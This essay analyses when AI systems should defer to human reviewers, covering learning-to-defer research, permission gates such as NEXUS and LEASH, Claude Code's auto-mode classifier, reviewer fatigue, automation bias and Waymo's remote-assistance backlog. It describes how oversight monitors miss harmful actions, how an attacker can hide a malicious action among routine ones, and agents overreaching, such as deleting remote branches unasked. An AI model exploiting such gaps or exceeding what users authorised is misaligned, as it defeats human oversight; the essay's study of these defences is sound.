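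Learning to defer makes a small change to the training objective. An ordinary reject option adds a fixed penalty for each case the system passes on, and learning to defer replaces that penalty with the reviewer's actual error on the case. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, as with a perfect reviewer. The system can also learn to defer fewer cases from a group that the reviewer treats unfairly. In their experiments, learning to defer made the combined decisions of system and reviewer more accurate or fairer, but they simulated the reviewers, so the results don't show how well a system can learn a real reviewer's habits.

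Such a system is hard to train directly because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, while neural network training relies on quantities that change smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020) provided a smooth substitute and proved it consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best combined rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. Later research covers harder versions of the problem, including choosing among several experts on a budget (*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, 2025) and working with experts who vary (*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, 2026).

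The best-known medical application is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research to choose between an AI's reading of a medical image and a clinician's. It compares the AI's confidence scores and clinicians' opinions with the true diagnoses in past cases to learn the ranges of scores in which clinicians do better than the AI. On UK breast-screening data, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from applying CoDoC to old cases, and Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical.

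CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score to decide whether to defer on a new image, although the clinicians' accuracy affects which scores lead it to defer. The score is enough when reviewers' strengths vary with it, but it wouldn't distinguish the headphones from the sofa, which have the same score.

In 2025, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the work between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The system scored 0.92 on data from its own source and 0.87 and 0.86 on outside data, using an index of how well it ordered patients by severity, where 1 is perfect.

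### Authorisation

Suppose a customer writes, "Would this qualify for a refund?" The agent looks at the photos, is 99% sure a refund is the right outcome, and proposes to pay one. But the customer only asked a question and might prefer a replacement. Even a perfectly calibrated score for whether the claim is valid doesn't measure what the customer authorised.

A system can often check a record to see whether a refund is authorised. This is easier and more reliable than having the model estimate it, which would mean defining an unauthorised refund as a wrong decision and training the model to lower its confidence accordingly. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind for AI agents. Before any tool runs, the agent submits a plan listing the permissions each step needs, and the gate compares them with the permissions the agent has.

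This kind of check is coarse because an agent with permission to issue refunds can refund any order, including one the customer only asked about. To catch such a mistaken refund, the gate would have to compare the action with what the customer said.

Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on AgentHarm, a public benchmark, using 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones that often call the same tools. The gate's input included the tools but not the user's request. It flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks and, by my calculation from the published precision, about 68% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Its permission, cost and reversibility checks could not make up for the missing request.

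### Four gates that combine signals

NEXUS is one of four recent designs that show how this works in practice. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues) decides which medical scans a group of classifiers should leave to a doctor. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) decides when a small model that operates a computer should hand over to a larger one. The Regret-Dominance Gate, from *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), decides when an autonomous system should slow down or call a person.

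| System | Signals | Tested against a confidence-only gate? | Share deferred | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Rule violations, tool arguments, risk score for the plan | No | Not held equal between gates | Synthetic plans and two public benchmarks |
| DEGRE | Confidence and entropy | Yes | 3–8%, against 3–17% for confidence alone | Public medical images |
| LEASH | Uncertainty at the start and at each step | Only as a predictor of failure | 43–64%, matched with random hand-over | 262 computer tasks |
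| Regret-Dominance Gate | Surprise and "regret" | No | 33% of simulated steps | Simulation and recorded agent runs |

**NEXUS** combines fixed rules with a learned risk score. Nine rules look for problems such as a missing permission, an irreversible action or a plan that exceeds its budget, and give each violation a severity. A separate check looks inside the tool calls for things like passwords and suspicious web addresses. The risk score comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. It uses nine features of the plan:

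- the number of steps
- whether any step is irreversible
- the number of steps that use files
- the number that use databases
- the number that use the network
- whether any step touches sensitive data
- the total estimated cost
- the number of different kinds of tool
- whether any step deletes something

Hossain and colleagues calibrated the score on separate examples. The agent's own confidence is not among the inputs.

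The gate then applies a list of rules in order. Two critical violations block the plan. One critical violation blocks it if the risk is at least 0.75, and otherwise the user has to confirm. A high-severity violation also requires confirmation, and a medium-severity one sends the plan back to the agent for revision. If none of these rules applies, the plan requires confirmation if its risk is at least 0.70 and runs otherwise.

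On 128 synthetic plans, NEXUS caught 97 of the 103 unsafe ones and stopped 1 of the 25 safe ones, the same numbers as the rules alone. Adding the risk score raised the share of plans given the right response out of four from 36.7% to 64.1%, by blocking 35 plans that the rules alone would have sent to the user for confirmation.

With a threshold of 0.70, the risk score alone caught only 37.9% of the unsafe plans. But in the same paper, a logistic regression retrained on the same nine features caught 94.2%, as many as the full system, and so did a more flexible model that also used the tool arguments. A single number built from the right information was therefore enough to decide whether a plan was safe. These tests support considering costs and side effects more than they support any particular way of combining them.

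NEXUS did worse on plans that Hossain and colleagues wrote without the rules' vocabulary. Of 35 plans that should have run, it blocked 3 and asked the user to confirm 13. On R-Judge, a public set of agent records, it caught seven more unsafe cases than the rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Memory of earlier steps made a larger difference. Reading a private file and sending a message may each be fine, but sending the file's contents to an outside address may not be. When NEXUS judged each turn separately, it caught none of 95 dangerous turns in multi-turn sessions. When it also tracked exposed data, permissions, blocked attempts and spending, it caught all 95 and stopped none of 25 legitimate sessions. Hossain and colleagues wrote the sessions to contain exactly these patterns, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well NEXUS would work in real use. The test does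 show that a gate can need information that no single action contains.

**The Regret-Dominance Gate** has one signal for novelty and another for risk. Surprise is a yes-or-no flag that goes up when an observation doesn't match any outcome the designers anticipated. The regret score is

P × S / T, with a maximum of 1.

P grows with the number of recent prompts the system has given the user. S rises when the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up. T is the user's remaining trust, which falls as regret accumulates. Below 0.6, the system carries on as usual if there is no surprise and becomes more cautious if there is. At 0.6 and above, it takes protective measures, and above a higher critical level (0.8 in some of the tests) it calls a person.

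Almohammadi and colleagues give the example of an elderly resident who takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5. The regret score is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, just short of the threshold. They define regret as a comparison between the chosen action and a better alternative, but no alternative appears in the formula. The score is closer to a measure of whether the user has stopped cooperating. That can be a useful warning in elderly care, but it is much less obviously relevant to an agent that moves files.

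In a simulation with a frozen sensor, a gate that used only surprise failed silently in 96 of 100 runs, while the full gate never did. The set-up almost guarantees this result, because a frozen sensor can't trigger a gate that depends on it. The simulation illustrates why a backup signal should come from a different source, but its failure rates don't predict anything about a real system.

Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the gate to recorded runs of AI models on 208 harmful AgentHarm scenarios. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of scenarios blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9%, an increase of 14 scenarios. For five of the seven models, the share changed by 0.6 percentage points or less. In the score, they replaced the user's response time with a severity weight for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4.0 for copyright. A live gate would have to classify each task before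 it could apply these weights. Since every scenario was harmful, the test also can't measure how many harmless tasks the gate would have stopped.

### When a new signal repeats the old one

The most serious objection to adding signals is that they may duplicate information already reflected in the agent's confidence score. If a blurred photo has already lowered the score, a separate blur detector adds work and more settings to get wrong, without improving any decisions.

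DEGRE combines two signals to decide when to defer to a human. It averages the predictions of three or five image classifiers, then measures the average's confidence, which is its highest probability, and its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more evenly spread. Nguyen Hong and colleagues treat entropy as a measure of disagreement between the classifiers. A small neural network is trained to predict from these two numbers whether the answer is wrong, and the system defers when the predicted chance of error is too high.

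With two possible diagnoses, however, entropy is just another way of writing confidence. If the average gives one diagnosis a probability p, the other must have 1 − p, and the entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With two possible diagnoses, confidence determines entropy, so a confidence of 0.90 always gives an entropy of 0.325. Suppose three classifiers all give a diagnosis 0.90 on one scan, while on another scan two give it 1.00 and one gives it 0.70. The average is 0.90 both times, so DEGRE receives identical inputs even though the classifiers agree only on the first scan. With three or more diagnoses, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, but it still doesn't measure disagreement directly.

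DEGRE nevertheless reports large gains. Its main measure is the error rate among automatic decisions, averaged over all levels of coverage, so the comparison is fair even though the gates deferred different shares of cases. On this measure, DEGRE was an average of 68.2% better than the confidence threshold across twelve datasets. On a set of head scans with three classifiers, the average error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.8%. The published rates for those scans are consistent with a test set of only 30 images, on which DEGRE deferred 2 and made 2 mistakes, while the confidence threshold deferred 4 and made 3.

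Nguyen Hong and colleagues did not test the trained network with confidence as its only input, so any real gain may come from the network and not from the second signal. When they used a fixed formula, with no training, to add a disagreement signal, the average error rate fell from 3.3% to 2.8% on the head scans but rose from 0.6% to 0.8% on lung scans for COVID-19.

LEASH uses the small model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, as its signal. It records them during 99 practice tasks, then measures whether the activations on a new task are closer to those from past successes or past failures. It checks once when the task arrives and again after every action. If the score from either check exceeds its threshold, Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task. The small model continues to monitor the task, and when the small model's uncertainty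 is high, Opus has to reconsider its next action.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four small models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer programs. LEASH completed 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks than handing over the same share at random. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, it completed 73.7% of tasks at 41 cents each, while Opus alone completed 72.9% at 51 cents each. Without monitoring Opus after the hand-over, LEASH completed 67.9%, so about half of its 12-point lead over random hand-overs for this model seems to come from that monitoring rather than from choosing when to defer.

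Wang and colleagues did not run a complete gate based on the small model's output confidence. They did compare how well the two kinds of score predict failure, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Small model | When | Best confidence score | LEASH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 | Start | 0.575 | 0.749 |
| Nemotron-3 | Each step | 0.488 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Start | 0.671 | 0.600 |
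| Qwen3.8-27B | Each step | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The internal signal was better in three of the four comparisons, so it sometimes contains information that output confidence lacks. This supports replacing a poor score with a better one rather than using both. The two checks in LEASH also overlap. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and no later monitoring, the success rate was 71.7% with only the check at every step and 67.9% with the check at the start added. The difference is only about ten tasks, but it gives no reason to think the additional check helped.

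A defender of the single threshold could add that the effort would be better spent improving the score. Shaikh proves that the calibration error in an imperfect hand-over policy's estimate of success limits the extra loss the policy can cause, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than devising a cleverer rule.

The objection applies mainly to signals that, like entropy, are further estimates of whether the agent is right. It is weaker against novelty, because photos A and B had identical confidence scores. It hardly applies to stakes, the reviewer's accuracy or authorisation, because even a perfect estimate of p wouldn't include the price of a camera, the reviewer's ignorance of furniture or the fact that the customer only asked a question.

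Before adding a signal, an organization can check for overlap by taking past cases with nearly the same confidence and seeing whether the new signal separates good outcomes from bad or expensive ones. It should then compare the old and new gates at the same number of reviews, since almost any gate lets fewer mistakes through if it sends more cases to review.

The camera example passes this test. With one threshold at 0.90, the shop pays for 300 reviews and its total cost is $2,980. If it also considers prices and still has only 300 reviews, it should use them on the 100 hard requests, the 20 cameras and 180 of the 200 middling requests. The agent then handles the other 20 middling requests, at an expected cost of $150, and the 680 cheaper easy ones, at an expected cost of $680. The reviews add $1,500, for a total of $2,330, so using prices saves $650 with the same number of reviews.

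## The case for asking people less often

A team of reviewers has only so many hours, and people approve by habit when nearly everything they see is harmless. The calculations so far included neither limit. They were based on an unlimited supply of reviews at $5 each, with the last review of the day as reliable as the first. With these limits, an unnecessary prompt does more harm than wasting $5, because it also makes the necessary prompts less useful.

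Suppose the shop's reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong on a day with 100 reviews and 12% wrong on a day with 300. At a threshold of 0.90, the shop loses $700 to the agent's mistakes, pays $1,500 for 300 reviews and loses $1,800 on the 36 cases the tired reviewer gets wrong, for a total of $4,000. At 0.80, the three amounts are $2,200, $500 and $100, for a total of $2,800. The 0.90 threshold was cheaper with a perfect reviewer, but 0.80 becomes cheaper once the reviewer's error rate on the busy day passes 4%.

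### Approving by habit

Anthropic makes this case most clearly. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it stops for permission before most of these actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands.

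Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have switched the prompts off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to allow some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Constant prompts can lead users to turn them off entirely.

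Survey evidence also supports asking less often. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

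Part of the trouble is that some prompts don't show users what they are approving, and asking less often would not make those prompts easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

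### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model handles most approvals. Anthropic made this mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the standard starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

One case in Anthropic's incident log began when a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the developer's own machine and others on a shared server. Anthropic describes the checks that an agent's actions go through in auto mode:

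1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run at once. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a rule, such as running one particular test command. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would exempt the riskiest commands from checking.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, since the developer can inspect them afterwards through version control.
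3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. In its first stage it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives a denial with a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block.
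6. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the incident, the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched some against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Under auto mode, that command would go to the classifier, which Anthropic expects to block it because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent could then delete the local branches or ask which others to remove.

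A doubtful action therefore usually goes back to the agent, and no person learns of it unless they look. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent normally just has to try once more.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

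Auto mode uses several signals, as the case for several signals recommends, rather than a single confidence threshold. Its classifier considers whether an action is reversible, where data would go and what the user authorised. Auto mode differs in that a model assesses these signals and almost never hands the decision to a person. A user can also add rules that always force a prompt or always block an action.

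Since describing the original design, Anthropic has moved the classifier to a newer model by default. An unattended run that reached the limit of 3 or 20 blocks used to end. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

### What the second stage gives up

Anthropic published separate error rates for the first stage alone and for the two stages together:

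| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real harmful actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

In the 52 real cases, the agent had tried to do more than the user authorised. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed can't be among them, so the miss rate on such actions is unknown. The sample is also small, and a 17% miss rate is only about 9 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

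In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

To see what the rates mean in use, assume that 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful and that the rates from the table hold for them:

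| Gate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 93 | 7 | 8,492 |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 |

With both stages, the gate blocks 483 actions, about one in six of them harmful. The second stage lets through about 10 more harmful actions but avoids about 8,100 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed harmful action does less damage than about 780 false alarms. If each false alarm took up $5 of a person's time, the break-even point would be $3,900 of damage per missed action. If a false alarm costs 5 cents because the agent just tries again, the break-even point falls to $39, which is less than many deleted branches are worth.

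This arithmetic favors the stricter first stage because retries take little effort. But at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, and the user would be answering prompts again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions. Real blocks come in clusters because a blocked agent often tries something similar. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so when auto mode returns to a person, the reason is more often a missing setting than an agent out of control.

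### What people catch

How good a 17% miss rate is depends on how attentive the human reviewer would be, so Anthropic measured what people catch. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the purpose. They knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded the tester's choice.

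The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, from which the remaining cells follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If auto mode and the tester had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, 6 more than auto mode alone. Under these conditions, having a person review every action as a second check stops almost nothing that the classifier misses.

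Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is some of the best available evidence that attention falls within a session, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, still lists as a hypothesis for others to test. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. If they were already in the habit of approving prompts, asking them five times a day instead of fifty might still get poor answers. These results are therefore stronger evidence for replacing the reviewer on routine commands than for the idea that people become careful when prompts are rare.

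The 13.6% figure may well not apply to developers in general. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database is at risk may check more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so they didn't test the classifier's main weakness, which is that it has to guess what a developer meant by a request like "clean up the PR". The developer already knows, so the gap between developers and the classifier could be much smaller on commands that depend on what the request meant.

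Anthropic also ran this study on its own product and published it to explain a change of default. The developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. He wants more independent confirmation. Outside groups have also tested auto mode, mostly against deliberate attacks. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, which also removes prompts but doesn't depend on a classifier.

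Reviewers were much more alert in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

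Several things could explain the difference between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and participants spent about two and a half minutes in total making decisions. The overreach was also milder, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. Even so, the result is good evidence that people can review an agent's actions to some extent.

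Yan's experiment also showed that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead people to block more overreach. For a second group, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants saw little more than half as many prompts as the first group but blocked slightly less of the overreach (53.9%). A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked about overreach, they approved it two times out of three.

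### Harm in real sessions

Tests with planted commands can't measure how much harm happens in ordinary use, so Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. One measured how severe the harm was, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live company database and 10 for leaking all of a company's source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

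Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe flagged sessions, and the safety pipeline may not flag the same share of sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Determining which mode is safer overall requires the flagging rates or a random sample of all sessions.

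Users also chose their own mode, and not at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's published collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work in which a mistake reaches severity 7, and they would show more serious harm even if both modes were equally good at stopping it. But auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do damage and biases the comparison in the opposite direction. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment on testers, but its size means little without random assignment.

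### Agreeing with the machine

Even a fresh reviewer who sees a system's proposal before deciding tends to go along with it and discount evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias. An approval prompt is an almost ideal setting for it, because the reviewer sees the proposal first and can accept it with one click.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A system that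 is wrong on 30% of cases is worse than most products a hospital would buy, so these results don't transfer directly to practice, but they show how strongly a suggestion can influence even an expert.

Automation bias lowers the value of a review where it matters most. A review helps only if the agent is wrong and the person notices. On a request like order 1182, a reviewer who catches every mistake saves an expected $18 for $5. One who catches 45.5% of the mistakes, like the experienced radiologists, saves $8.19, and the review is still worthwhile. For a middling refund the same reviewer saves $3.41, and it isn't. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, saves $2.45 on order 1182, so the shop would do better not to ask at all. (These figures leave out the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision, which would make reviews look worse.)

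Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra work. Refusing a prompt often means extra work for a developer who wants to finish a task.

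Automation bias can be small. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found it in 9.0% of cases for members of the American public and 3.9% for West Point cadets. An organization can't assume that any of these numbers is its own reviewers' error rate, but it can test them by planting known mistakes among the cases it sends for review and counting how many they catch.

### When reviewers run out of time

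A reviewer who stays alert and sceptical all day can still handle only so many cases an hour. Suppose one reviewer needs three minutes per case on average, which makes 20 an hour, and requests reach the reviewer at a rate of *a* per hour. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

*a* / (20 × (20 − *a*)) hours.

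| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 24 | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 16 requests an hour to 19 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. At 24, the reviewer falls behind by four cases every hour. A small change in the threshold can therefore overload a reviewer who was keeping up.

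The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. Often they don't, because the same difficulty arises in many cases at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went well, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose markedly above the usual volume, answers slowed,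 and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's vehicles recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours. That figure overstates the backlog because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. But a car that waits in an intersection blocks the people behind it, so refusing to act until someone answers, which is a safe default for a payment, is much less safe for a car in the road. Emergency services also had to wait for human help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and that one wait on hold lasted 53 minutes.

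Requests from one city could exhaust a remote-assistance team that is large enough on a normal day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each request takes one minute, 70 people can answer 4,200 an hour. If 829 cars in one city each asked once every ten minutes, they would make 4,974 requests an hour. Both rates are assumptions, and the 829 cars were not necessarily all out at once.

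Waymo responded to the outage mostly by having its cars ask for help less often, though it could have hired more assistants instead. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and said after the outage that it was adapting them to its current scale. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and leads to fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. The power-cut marker is an additional signal that lets the cars proceed more often without asking, so the arguments for using several signals and for asking people less often can support the same design. Whether the old confirmations were worth having depends on how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone.

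*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer with limited capacity and fatigue. A gate gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score and passes the riskier ones to the reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the 45th review is 60% reliable.

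| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was worse than escalating selectively at all three capacities. Turan notes that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and no one has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real people. The best policies still escalated about two-thirds of the actions, because Turan chose hard cases on which the risk score was poor. Fatigue alone therefore doesn't justify a gate that rarely escalates. The gate must also decide accurately without a person, so auto mode's error rates matter as much to Anthropic's argument as the testers' error rates do.

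An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless, routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions tired the reviewer enough that the malicious one got through 40% of the time. When the gate escalated 26%, the malicious action never got through until the attacker had added about 100 routine ones.

### Which questions to keep

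Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Rejecting a plan often means preferring another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger, but it does suggest that they read plans rather than approving them by reflex. A plan arrives once per task, in ordinary language, when the user is thinking about the goal, while a permission prompt interrupts them over a single command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin, instead of relying on approval of each action.

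People also check some commands more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Asking for approval only on these requests would limit the prompts to those people are most willing to read.

Reviewers can do better when they are shown which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other models. The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic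 reasoning. The true difference could be from about 1 to 14 points, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the accuracy figure.

Anthropic still recommends manual review for some work. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves when changing important live systems. The engineers Vorwerck describes also limit their use of auto mode. One checks live infrastructure by hand, and another, a platform manager at the health company Garner, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

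Advice to leave auto mode for sensitive work only helps if the user notices that the work has become sensitive. A session that starts as a small bug fix can end three hours later with a command that changes a live database, when the developer is no longer watching. The classifier blocks such changes by default, but it misses some harmful actions and can mistake an earlier remark for consent. A rule that always requires a prompt before database changes doesn't depend on the classifier. If such changes are rare, the developer may see one prompt that day instead of the fifty that would have made clicking "approve" a habit.

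## Whether the confidence score can be trusted

The three positions depend on the confidence score to different degrees. A single threshold relies on it completely. A gate with several signals can stop some actions that the score alone would let through. A gate that rarely refers decisions to people needs its automatic decisions to be good, because nobody will correct them. In each case, trusting the score means trusting two separate properties.

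### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score ranks well if wrong decisions tend to get lower scores than right ones, which AUROC measures. It is calibrated if its values match the actual success rates. A score can have either property without the other.

Three agents could handle the shop's 1,000 refund requests identically, with 916 right decisions and 84 wrong ones, but report different confidence scores. The first reports the true chance that each decision is right (0.98, 0.85 or 0.60). The second reports half of that (0.49, 0.425 or 0.30), so it ranks the decisions in the same order but its scores are far too low. The third reports 0.916 for every decision. Its score is calibrated, since 91.6% of its decisions are right, but contains no information about which ones.

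| Agent's score | Cost with a threshold of 0.90 | Cost of reviewing the 300 lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Half the true chance | $5,000 | $2,200 |
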